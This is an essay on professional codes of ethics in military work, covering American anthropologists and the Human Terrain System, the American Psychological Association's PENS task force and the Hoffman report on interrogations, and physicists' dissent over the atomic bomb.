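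Critics blamed the politics of the decade, but the job market had also changed. In the 1960s the great majority of American anthropologists worked in universities. From 1986 most worked elsewhere, many of them for companies or government agencies that expected to keep some results private. These anthropologists complained that the 1971 code suited only professors. It was hard to defend a rule that a large share of members broke in their everyday work. But in allowing private market research for companies, the association also allowed secret work for intelligence agencies, though it could have treated the two separately.

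In May 1995 the American Anthropological Association stopped hearing complaints against members. The commission behind that decision reported that the association could not run fair hearings and had never asked members to subscribe to its code. The commission also thought it unfair to apply the code to people who had not joined the association. It worried that if the association could investigate only a few charges, it would seem to approve of the conduct it did not investigate.

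From then on the association could teach ethics, advise members facing a difficult decision, and revise its code. It could also criticize a program publicly or refuse to advertise its jobs, but it could not establish what a particular anthropologist had done. Joe Watkins, who chaired the ethics committee in 2000, told Price that the association would neither investigate nor reprimand a member caught spying. He hoped that public awareness might work instead, as the clowns of Pueblo societies keep people in line by ridiculing them.

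The association soon broke its own ban on judging complaints. In a 2000 book, the journalist Patrick Tierney accused two scientists, Napoleon Chagnon and James Neel, of gravely harming the Yanomami people of the Amazon. The association set up a task force, which criticized both the book and the scientists in 2002. Members later voted 846 to 338 to rescind the report, according to Inside Higher Ed. The American Anthropological Association (2005) explained that the members believed the inquiry had violated the ban and had treated the accused unfairly. In the same round of voting, they withdrew the censure of Boas, a critic of spying, and so had undone both of the association's best-known judgments on colleagues.

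### The 2007 statement on Human Terrain

The association could still judge a program. In October 2007, after a month of heavy press coverage of the Human Terrain System (HTS), its executive board published a statement with five objections to the program (full text in American Anthropological Association, 2007).

The board raised five objections to anthropologists working as military contractors in a war zone. They would not always be able to distinguish themselves from soldiers, so they could not reliably tell people who they were and what they were doing. Their duties to the unit could conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied. Those people could not freely give or refuse consent. Commanders might use the anthropologists' information to choose targets, immediately or much later. Finally, if the world came to associate anthropology with American military operations, other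 anthropologists and the people they worked with could be in serious danger.

The board's last argument in 2007 was one Boas had made in 1919, when he predicted that spies would bring suspicion on honest researchers. The council that censured him also worried about fieldwork, but it treated Boas, who had exposed the spying, as the danger.

The board expressed disapproval of HTS, calling it "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". It had no record of actual harm. The first team had been in Afghanistan for less than nine months, and the board acknowledged that its commission on military work had not studied the program systematically. Most of its objections describe what could or probably would happen. That is enough to support the objection about consent, since the problem with interviewing someone in front of armed soldiers is clear before any harm results. The objection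 about targeting needed evidence of how commanders used the reports, and hardly any was public in 2007.

The board instead wanted anthropologists to improve government policy by spreading their knowledge as widely as possible in public debate. This might help with the next decision about whether to go to war, but it offered little to a commander in Khost who had to decide that week whose house to search.

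### Two reports from one commission

The board had created CEAUSSIC, its commission on work with security and intelligence agencies, in November 2005. The immediate question was whether the association's newsletter should carry job advertisements from such agencies. The members included Price, a persistent critic of military anthropology, as well as Kerry Fosher, who worked for Marine Corps intelligence, and Laura McNamara of Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons.

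The commission completed its report four days after the board's statement on HTS and took a very different tone. In their *Final Report* (2007), Peacock, Albro and colleagues wrote, "We do not oppose anthropologists engaging with the military", though they did not encourage anyone to seek such work. They had found anthropologists teaching at military colleges, training soldiers before deployment and studying the armed forces as organizations, and they thought a single rule for all these jobs made no sense. They wanted the association to offer counseling to members considering a post and to vet job advertisements.

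Some readers took this as a retreat. In *Final report launched*, the blogger lorenz (2007) announced that the association no longer opposed collaboration with the CIA and the military. But the commission had also written that some kinds of work would violate the code and that the profession must repudiate them. According to an Inside Higher Ed account that lorenz quotes, a graduate student who defended scholarly work with the military at the annual meeting that November ended up in tears, and the audience applauded a suggestion that the association expel anyone who worked with the military. The association had given up the procedure it would have needed to expel members fairly.

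The commission then spent a year studying HTS itself. ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) reports that the commission's chair, Robert Albro, said it had conducted dozens of interviews with current and former participants. The commission's report, dated October 14, 2009, came out at the annual meeting in Philadelphia that December. The title describes HTS as a "proof of concept program".

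The commission's main complaint was that HTS combined research and data collection with gathering intelligence and serving as a tactical tool for fighting insurgents, so an anthropologist thinking of joining could not tell beforehand whether she could follow her code of ethics. The program's managers denied that it was an intelligence operation. *Anthropology Association Condemns Work with U.S. Counterinsurgency* (Stein, 2009) quotes the commission's reply that HTS sat within a military intelligence organization, that officials had reportedly presented it as an intelligence asset, and that its data would probably end up in intelligence work whether or not anyone intended it.

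The commission found that military missions decided what HTS researchers studied and that nobody outside reviewed the work. The researchers collected their data in a war, as part of a campaign against insurgents, among people who might feel coerced. The commission concluded that ethnography under those conditions "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". It advised the association to tell job seekers that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's ethics. Transcend Media Service's *When Scholars Join the Slaughter* (2010) reprints the main findings and includes the commission's reminder that constructive work with the military remained possible.

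The two reports are consistent. In 2007 the commission recommended judging each job by its details, and in 2009 it examined one job in detail and rejected it. In Times Higher Education's *The support troops are getting flak*, Albro said that social scientists could give guidance from the rear but should not be on the front lines. This rule is easy to apply, but it does not cover a danger the commission had described two years earlier, that an adviser could help the military infiltrate local institutions, perhaps without leaving her office.

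The 2009 findings carry more weight than the board's statement because the commission had talked to people who did the work. But the findings have the same gap as the military's own evaluations of HTS. The commission interviewed program staff, so Iraqi and Afghan villagers still had no chance to say how freely they had answered.

### The pledge and the new codes

Without waiting for the commission, some anthropologists, including Price and Roberto González, formed the Network of Concerned Anthropologists in 2007 and asked colleagues to sign a pledge not to take part in counterinsurgency. The network said anthropologists should not directly assist American forces in combat. Organizers collected signatures department by department and had them mailed to George Mason University in Virginia. The military blog Small Wars Journal posted a mocking version of the pledge, with the mailing address,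 and offered it to any reader who was a "pansy".

Signing was voluntary and breaking the pledge carried no penalty. It could still help an anthropologist who wanted to turn down a job, because she could see that colleagues had publicly promised to do the same. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that a code for engineers has force only when engineers can expect each other to follow it. The list of signatures gave anthropologists some evidence that their colleagues would keep the pledge. Signers also committed to more than the association's code required. An anthropologist who believed that counterinsurgency was sometimes right could still accept every rule in the code about consent and harm.

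In February 2009 the association adopted new language against secret research, according to the reading list in the Online Ethics Center's *Social Scientists and the Human Terrain System (HTS) Project*. Under the revised code, anthropologists were not to work secretly, misrepresent their sponsors, or withhold results from the people they studied while sharing them with others. The code allowed exceptions, for example where disclosure would put the people studied at risk.

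The association fully rewrote its code in 2012. Under the new principles, research that deceives participants about its sponsor or purpose is a breach of ethics, and compartmented work is ethically problematic. The 1971 code had instructed anthropologists to refuse classified research in general, but the 2012 principles instruct them to resolve the ethical questions it raises in light of the other principles. An anthropologist who studies army mechanics and writes a classified report about them could probably satisfy the 2012 principles if the mechanics knew what she was doing, whereas under the 1971 code she would have had to turn the job down.

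### Did any of this change the program?

HTS grew after the board condemned it. In May 2008 the House Armed Services Committee encouraged the Pentagon to provide human terrain teams to its Pacific, Southern and Africa commands, in a passage that Forte quotes. The commission counted 417 employees for its 2009 report, and Time reported that December that the number had passed 500 and was rising.

The association probably made recruitment harder. Ben Wintersteen, who had a master's degree in anthropology and had just finished HTS training, told Time that its stance was discouraging "a lot of highly motivated, ethical, critical anthropologists". His class of about 50 had roughly 13 social scientists, five of them with doctorates. Circling the Lion's Den's *American anthropologists unhappy with* (2009) lists 417 employees in the whole program, 49 of them with PhDs.

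Nobody published figures, such as the number of qualified applicants before and after October 2007, that would show whether the association's statement that year kept anthropologists out of the program. The program also struggled because the work was dangerous, the contractor hired carelessly, and few American anthropologists, whatever their views, knew Iraq or Afghanistan well. Fondacaro told Time that recruits with regional expertise were "very rare". The quarrels of the Vietnam years may also have done more than the 2007 statement to keep anthropologists away. McFate complained that over thirty years the discipline had become "hermetically sealed within its ivory tower".

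Wintersteen thought that if the association did keep good people out, soldiers and local civilians would suffer, since both depended on sound analysis. The army filled the posts anyway, often with people who had no training in anthropology and had never had to learn its code. Felix Moos, a University of Kansas anthropologist who helped train the teams, argued in Times Higher Education that a culturally aware army "will kill fewer, rather than more, innocent civilians". He may have been right, but a better-qualified researcher would still have been interviewing people under guard and handing over reports she could not control. Wintersteen himself said brigade staffs were under intense pressure to encourage anthropologists to "give up the subject", and that nobody could tell when someone in the field was breaking the rules.

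There is little sign that the association changed how the program worked. The board objected in 2007 to the conditions for consent, and in 2009 the commission found the same potentially coercive settings and still no outside review. Iraqi law led to the biggest change in the staff's position, from contractors to government employees.

There is also little reason to credit the association with closing HTS. The program ended seven years after the board's statement. Congress held back money in 2010 in response to complaints about fraud, racism and harassment. CounterPunch had good reason to credit the anthropologists, but it counted them as one group of opponents alongside taxpayers who resented the expense and officers who wanted the money for other things. The critics did give journalists a respectable authority to quote, which may have made HTS harder to defend once American brigades were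 leaving.

The association had more influence over its own members. In *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association*, cmenzies (2009) wrote that there was less to argue about by the 2009 meeting because most anthropologists seemed to agree that work like HTS raised serious ethical problems. But the commission had ruled only on what could count as anthropology, so the army could continue the same interviews under another name, and Price predicted in 2010 that it would.

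### The war or the work?

Defenders of military anthropology suspected the association of presenting its dislike of the Iraq war as an ethical objection. In a review of *Anthropologists in Arms*, a book by the philosopher George Lucas, Pilon found it ironic that the association wanted its members to keep their distance from the military just as policy makers were learning to value cultural knowledge.

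The board's 2007 statement strengthened the critics' case by describing the war as "widely recognized as a denial of human rights" and based on faulty intelligence. Neither claim had any bearing on whether an Afghan farmer could refuse an interview. The association's history also fits the charge. Its members served in large numbers in the Second World War with little protest, then rebelled over Vietnam. The American Anthropological Association concedes in an ethics handbook that the dilemmas of government-funded research would probably not have surfaced if the Vietnam War had been less unpopular.

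Some prominent opponents of HTS openly criticized the war itself. Price wrote that anthropologists could make a conquest gentler without changing its "neocolonial nature". In November 2009 Stacey Fritz, a doctoral student and member of the Network of Concerned Anthropologists, debated Kathleen Reedy of HTS in Alaska. By Fritz's account, Reedy defended her work by saying that she controlled what she passed on to the army. In an interview about the debate, which Transcend Media Service republished, Fritz doubted that good intentions could help when the policy itself was wrong, and said that an army doing what Iraqis wanted would leave. That objection would apply even if HTS researchers obtained informed consent.

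In its 2007 report, the commission contrasted the "good" war of the 1940s with the "bad" one in Vietnam, and warned anthropologists not to let their approval or disapproval of a government's policies decide what counted as ethical work. Most of the objections to HTS do not depend on disapproval of the war. Even if the soldiers had been protecting a village from massacre, a villager would have found it hard to send their interviewer away and would not have known who would read his answers. The war's unpopularity may explain why anthropologists looked so closely at the program, but it does not make their findings untrue.

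Boas's objection to scientists who used research as a cover for spying does not depend on which war the spying served. It applies to Lothrop's work in Central America in the First World War, which Boas opposed, and equally to his work in Lima in the Second, against Nazi Germany. It does not apply to the many anthropologists who worked openly for the government in the 1940s. Most of the commission's 2009 criteria do not depend on the war either. The exception is its complaint that HTS served the goals of counterinsurgency, which counts against a researcher only if those goals, or the methods armies use to pursue them, are wrong.

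## What happened when psychologists' ethics rules were written with the Defense Department?

Unlike the anthropologists' association, the American Psychological Association (APA), the professional body of US psychologists, responded to the wars after 2001 by declaring in 2005 that psychologists could ethically help the military question prisoners. In July 2015, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) concluded that APA officials had secretly coordinated the 2005 rules with Pentagon psychologists. The APA reversed its position the next month. Several people named in the report call it false and have been suing over it since 2017.

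### Psychologists and the interrogations

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the United States held terrorism suspects at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba and in secret CIA prisons. President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding and sleep deprivation, to break the will of prisoners who would not talk. The Secretary of Defense approved similar techniques for the military, but not waterboarding.

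Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed much of the CIA's program as contractors. Both had worked at a military survival school, where instructors play captors so that American troops can practice resisting interrogation. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that neither had any experience as an interrogator, and that the CIA had paid their company $81 million. Mitchell has described on television how he waterboarded prisoners himself.

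At Guantanamo and similar sites, military psychologists served on behavioral science consultation teams, which advised interrogators. A team psychologist might suggest how to win a prisoner's trust or pressure him. She faced a harsher form of dual loyalty than a military doctor did, because the prisoner was not her patient and her employer regarded him as an enemy.

On November 30, 2004, the New York Times reported on a leaked document in which the Red Cross alleged that psychologists at Guantanamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". Within days, APA's leaders were discussing a task force.

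### An ethics code that gave way to orders

The APA's code already had a weakness in Standard 1.02, which covers conflicts between the code and the law. Under a 2002 revision, psychologists facing such a conflict had to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve it. If they failed, they could follow the law or another "governing legal authority". An army psychologist could therefore object to an order, lose the argument and obey without violating the code. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who said they had only followed orders.

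Hoffman and colleagues found that the important changes came before September 11, so the revision was not written for Guantanamo. They also found that prison psychologists, private practitioners and expert witnesses had all wanted relief from conflicts between the code and the law. It seems harsh to punish a therapist for handing over a patient's records when a judge orders her to. But somebody raised the Nuremberg problem while APA was revising the code, and officials did not follow it up. Luegenbiehl and Davis want a code to give professionals grounds for refusal, and Standard 1.02 no longer gave psychologists those grounds once a superior with legal authority insisted.

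### Ten seats

In January 2005, APA's staff suggested ten people for the Presidential Task Force on Ethics and National Security, known as PENS. Four were military or Pentagon psychologists. The board approved the task force in February but set the list aside and asked for nominations.

Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo, sent a letter to APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, the day before the selection committee met. The committee also had a binder of 111 nominees, about 70 percent of whom did not work for the military or the government. It gave six of the ten seats to defense psychologists, five of whom Dunivin had named in her letter. The chair, Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter, had no vote, so the defense members had a six-to-three majority over Jean Maria Arrigo, Nina Thomas and Michael Wessells.

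Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran APA's most influential department. He helped plan the task force and attended its meeting as an observer, where he argued forcefully for a clear public statement. APA did not disclose the marriage.

The most influential defense member was Colonel Morgan Banks, a senior psychologist at the Army Special Operations Command. He and Dunivin had already drafted the Army's policy on psychologists in interrogations, which required methods to be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". Banks proposed the same formula to the task force by email. Behnke then wrote a message recommending the formula, and Moorehead-Slaughter posted the message under her own name. Both admitted to the investigators that Behnke had written nearly all her messages to the group.

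Most voting members of the PENS task force worked for the Defense Department, whose practices they were judging. One said that he could not publicly oppose the US government. The task force needed people who knew interrogation work, but the anthropologists' commission had also included security insiders without letting them control the outcome.

### Two and a half days

The task force met in APA's boardroom from June 24 to 26, 2005, and Behnke drafted its report as the members talked.

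Wessells, an expert on protecting children in war zones, wanted psychologists to follow the Geneva Conventions whatever the government's lawyers said. In 2002 the Justice Department had said that physical pain counted as torture only if it resembled the pain of organ failure or death. A rule against "torture" would mean little if psychologists had to accept that definition. The defense members said they sympathized but could not accept limits beyond US law. APA's president-elect, Gerald Koocher, called international law a distraction.

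On the second day Wessells pressed for limits on particular methods. Behnke's draft barred psychologists from advising on techniques that would cause psychological distress, with a large exception for preventing violence. Banks objected even to this and handwrote a replacement that prohibited nothing. In it he reminded psychologists that the person under interrogation might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

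The final report contained twelve guidelines. Psychologists could advise on interrogations but could not take part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. They could not treat a prisoner and also help question him. They could read his medical file, as Banks had asked, but not use it against his safety or well-being. The report also held that APA's code applied to national security work, which a senior CIA psychologist had disputed the year before. But it did not settle whether a psychologist could recommend keeping a prisoner awake for days.

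Less than a week later, APA's board declared an emergency and adopted the report as policy, a decision that normally belonged to the association's elected council. APA told the public that the report set "strict ethical boundaries".

Arrigo became the best-known dissenter. Before the meeting she had asked whether a professional body could enforce ethical rules on secret work, and Koocher had dismissed the question. She had also suggested, without success, inviting the American Medical Association's ethicist. She later put her papers in a university archive, and in August 2007 she took her complaints to the broadcaster *Democracy Now!*. She told Hoffman and colleagues that she had felt intense pressure to go along with the larger group of defense members and APA leaders. Her notes helped them reconstruct the meeting, although the group had stopped members from taking notes toward the end of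 the first day. Koocher attributed her criticism to a "troubled upbringing", because she had told the task force that her father had taken part in torture for the CIA's wartime predecessor.

APA's leaders pointed out that Arrigo, Thomas and Wessells had all accepted the report. The three accepted it partly because Behnke promised a casebook with specific examples. Wessells remembered him saying it would take four to six months. Six months later nobody had started it, and Wessells resigned. All three conceded to the investigators that a firm dissent at the meeting might have made a difference.

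### The psychologist as safety monitor

Banks and Behnke defended the policy to the investigators by saying that psychologists protect prisoners. People with total power over others tend to become harsher unless someone stops them, and a psychologist should be good at noticing when this starts. Survival schools use psychologists to keep instructors from hurting trainees. A prisoner at Guantanamo had few other protectors, so if psychologists left, the interrogation might continue with nobody watching for harm.

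Michael Gelles, a psychologist with the navy's criminal investigators and later a member of PENS, is the best evidence for this view. In late 2002 he warned his superiors about abusive interrogations at Guantanamo. The warning reached the navy's top lawyer, Alberto Mora, whose protests helped persuade Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to withdraw his approval of the harsher methods in January 2003. An outsider would not have seen the records and so could not have raised the alarm. But Gelles worked for an investigative service with its own chain of command, not for the officers running the interrogations.

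The consultation team at Guantanamo did not have that independence. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported in 2008 that the team's psychologist and psychiatrist, under pressure to get results, had helped write a memo in October 2002 listing harsher methods. They also warned in the memo that such methods were likely to produce inaccurate information. Commanders drew on the list when they asked the Pentagon to approve harsher methods.

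Hoffman and colleagues explain why this could easily happen again under the PENS report's rules. The same psychologist was expected to help make an interrogation effective and to stop it when it went too far. She would have to challenge colleagues she needed to work with the next day, while they believed an answer might prevent an attack. Without a written limit to cite, she would have only her own opinion that they had crossed a line. The comparison with survival schools also fails, because trainees consent and nobody's safety depends on what they reveal.

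The task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring safety. Gelles pointed out that this would have stopped them from giving the kind of advice they give to police. He also doubted that psychologists were especially suited to monitoring.

A psychologist's presence could even protect the interrogator legally. Under the Justice Department's 2002 memos, an interrogator who had consulted experts beforehand could use that to show he had not intended severe mental harm. Critics suspected that APA had kept psychologists involved in interrogations for this reason, but the investigators found no evidence that its officials had thought of it.

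Gelles's case shows that a psychologist inside the system can prevent some abuse. It does not support the PENS rules, which gave psychologists neither an independent superior nor a clear limit to enforce.

### The members overrule their leaders

For three years after the task force met, opponents in APA's council tried to pass resolutions against interrogation work at Guantanamo and similar sites. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Behnke worked privately with military psychologists to defeat the resolutions and often cleared APA's public statements with Banks first.

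Opponents then used a petition to put the issue to the whole membership. In September 2008, members voted 8,792 to 6,157 for a resolution that psychologists should not work where the authorities held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution. Psychologists could still work there for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group. The resolution became APA policy but not part of the ethics code, so APA could not discipline a member for ignoring it.

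The council amended Standard 1.02 in February 2010, nearly five years after the PENS report. It removed the permission to follow the law when a conflict between law and ethics could not be resolved, and added that nobody could use the standard to justify violating human rights. A therapist could still obey a judge's order for a patient's records, but an army psychologist could no longer answer a complaint about abuse by citing an order.

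### The Hoffman report

In October 2014 the New York Times reporter James Risen published *Pay Any Price*, which accused APA of supporting the government's interrogation program. The following month APA's board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor and a lawyer at Sidley Austin. His team of six lawyers spent nearly eight months investigating, reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. APA opened its files to them, including years of emails. The lawyers could not compel anyone to testify, and they had no security clearances. Their evidence about APA's conduct is therefore much better than their evidence about the Pentagon's, a weakness they acknowledge.

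They concluded that Behnke and other APA officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the ethical guidelines loose, so that psychologists would face no tighter limits than the Pentagon's own. They found that the APA officials' main motive was to please the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists, gave the field millions of dollars in grants and contracts, and had run a project that trained psychologists to prescribe drugs. The APA officials also wanted good publicity and continued growth for the profession.

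From 1991 to 2004, APA refused military advertisements because the armed forces discriminated against gay people. But by the time of PENS, improving relations with the Pentagon had become a priority.

The investigators found that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more. They did not find that the officials knew about the enhanced interrogation program, or that the CIA had influenced the task force. The charge of deliberate avoidance is serious, but narrower than what Risen's critics of APA had alleged. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* states more strongly that APA colluded with the Pentagon in connection with a torture program.

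Nadine Kaslow, a recent APA president, told Psychiatric News she was sorry "for us not listening to the critics". On August 7, 2015, the council voted to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The vote was 157 to 1, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page. Larry James, a retired army colonel who had served at Guantanamo and on the task force, cast the only vote against. The ban does not cover ordinary police work in the United States.

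Unlike the anthropologists' condemnation of the Human Terrain System, this decision had a quick effect. By the end of 2015 the military had sharply reduced its use of psychologists at Guantanamo, and in January 2016 a senior Pentagon official wrote to ask APA to reconsider. The council added a prohibition on torture to the enforceable code in 2016, but the broader ban on interrogation work remained a policy outside the code. In 2018 the council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees at Guantanamo, and the interrogation ban has stayed in place.

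### The colonels' reply

Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman published a long rebuttal of Hoffman's report in October 2015. They called the report a "prosecutorial brief" and accused Hoffman of leaving out "very restrictive" Pentagon guidelines that governed interrogations when PENS met. If those guidelines already ruled out abuse, APA could match its policy to them without permitting abuse. A task force of military psychologists also questioned the report's accuracy and completeness.

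*Attacks on Hoffman Report from Military Psychologists Obfuscate Detainee Abuse*, published by TRANSCEND Media Service, responds that the rebuttal missed the main finding, that officials had secretly shaped APA policy to suit the military. It also argues that the Pentagon continued to authorize and condone abuse after 2004. Hoffman and colleagues had written that Pentagon guidance at the time did not prohibit sleep deprivation or stress positions, so the two sides disagree about what the rules said as well as people's motives.

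In 2016, APA hired Hoffman again to consider whether the Pentagon policies affected his conclusions, but this did little to settle the matter. Former chairs of APA's ethics committee objected that he might have a conflict of interest. Their objection was reasonable, since APA was asking him to judge criticism of his own work.

Behnke and the four people who wrote the rebuttal sued Hoffman, his firm and APA for defamation in Ohio in 2017. A judge there ruled that he lacked jurisdiction, and the five filed again in Washington that August, according to The Psychology Times' *Hoffman Report Defamation Suit Continues in Washington DC* (2018). The Washington trial court dismissed the case under a local law that protects people who speak on public issues from baseless suits. Banks, Dunivin and James appealed. In *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld that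 law and sent the remaining questions back to a smaller panel.

On May 15, 2026, the panel reversed the dismissal and sent the case back to the trial court so the parties could gather evidence. In a brief supporting the defendants, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) explains that the panel focused on whether a juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the Hoffman report. In June, the defendants asked for a rehearing.

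The reversal does not mean the report is false. If the colonels count as public officials, they must prove that the authors knew a statement was untrue or seriously doubted it. The defendants could therefore win even if they had misread the Pentagon's rules, and the court might never decide who was right about PENS.

Some military psychologists have not forgiven APA. In the Center for Deployment Psychology's *The Society for Military Psychology celebrates 75 years as a charter division*, one who had deployed and later worked for the Pentagon as a civilian wrote about giving up APA membership and feeling "betrayed" by APA's acceptance of the report.

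### Drafting, benefiting and checking

Banks and Dunivin helped write a professional rule that would govern their own work. They had useful knowledge, but a rule that declared the work unethical could have damaged their careers. Behnke, who drafted the rule, became a paid Pentagon contractor in 2006, working on its training program for interrogation psychologists. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that APA's board knew. The profession also benefited in 2006, when the Pentagon adopted a policy that gave psychologists a prominent part in interrogations, while the main associations of doctors and psychiatrists took stricter positions.

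Few people could check the results. Unlike the anthropologists' association, APA still heard complaints against its members. In 2002 it was investigating a complaint about Gelles's treatment of a soldier suspected of spying. Mel Gravitz, a psychologist with long ties to the CIA, warned Behnke that acting against Gelles could harm national security. Behnke told the investigators that this did not influence him. He later took over the case while the APA investigator, who believed Gelles had broken the code, was temporarily away. The ethics committee unanimously cleared Gelles.

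In 2003 some CIA staff protested that Mitchell's work was unethical. Gravitz wrote an opinion for Mitchell and the agency arguing that they should interpret APA's code "flexibly" and give weight to a duty to protect the nation. Mitchell kept working on interrogations. APA's ethics committee did not know about this interpretation of its code, so it could not correct it. Psychologists also need a license to practice, which should have given the public another safeguard. But complaints to the licensing authorities in Texas, Ohio and New York about three psychologists involved in interrogations all failed.

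The Pentagon's 2005 guidelines may have been as strict as Banks maintains, but the Pentagon could change them in secret. A psychologist who objected would have found nothing more specific in her profession's rules.

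## How much did physicists change weapons programs from the inside?

Michael Gelles could warn the navy about abuse at Guantanamo because he worked inside the system. Scientists who join weapons programs often hope for similar influence. Physicists had the best chance of getting it, because they had a standing with the government that no anthropologist or psychologist ever had. In 1939 Leo Szilard wrote the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the Second World War, could not have succeeded without scientists like Szilard.

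An adviser's influence is still easy to overrate. Officials may hear advice and reject it, or appear to follow it when they had already decided to do the same thing.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British bomb program because he feared that Germany would get the weapon first. He moved to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico when the Americans absorbed the British effort. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

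In 1985, Rotblat published a memoir of his departure, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. Most of the colleagues who shared his doubts stayed because of scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to speak up once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

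Once Rotblat had announced that he was leaving, he could not discuss any of this with his colleagues. Security officers had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, although James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had given him permission. The rest was easy to disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted on silence. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was going. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York.

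In *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), the physicist Frank von Hippel calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and the colleagues most likely to follow him did not know he had left for moral reasons. He had more influence later as an outsider. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control from 1957, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

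### The Franck report and the scientific panel

The strongest objections to using the bomb came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had designed the reactors that made plutonium. In June 1945 the chemist and physicist James Franck, who had worked on Germany's poison gas program in the First World War, chaired a seven-member committee there that included Szilard.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics. The country would then need an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race, and other nations would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city. The committee wanted to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or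 on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report added that even people who thought an agreement impossible should want to delay the arms race.

Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's group was right about the race, but it is less clear that demonstrating the bomb on a barren island would have prevented it, because the demonstration might have alarmed Stalin as Hiroshima did. Von Hippel writes that Stalin had started a bomb program in 1943, using intelligence about the Allied one, and gave it much higher priority after Hiroshima.

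The report came too late. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, had recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left it with an assistant, along with a note from Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report, but an aide summarized its main arguments for him on June 26, as Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

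Stimson's committee did consult four scientists: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They replied on June 16, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving political and military problems.

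Von Hippel objects that the panel answered too narrow a question. The Interim Committee had asked whether a demonstration could persuade Japan as effectively as bombing its cities, and so left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

The panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. So the government followed the panel's advice when it supported an existing plan, and mostly disregarded the advice that would have required a change. The panel's agreement was still useful to officials. According to the Nuclear Museum, they wanted the Interim Committee to show that the War Department had not made the decision alone.

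### What the Chicago scientists wanted

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, another official at the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed them five options, and each scientist put the number of his choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945) gives the results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
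| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

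Of those who voted, 83 percent wanted some kind of demonstration, but 87 percent would accept military use, at least as a last resort. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague. It could mean a blast over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base, and an official who favored bombing could add those votes to the first group and claim a majority of 61 percent. About a third of the academic staff whom Daniels polled did not vote.

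Szilard tried to reach the President directly. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before receiving it, and failed to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, to pass his arguments to Truman. He then turned to a petition. In the accompanying letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he noted that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

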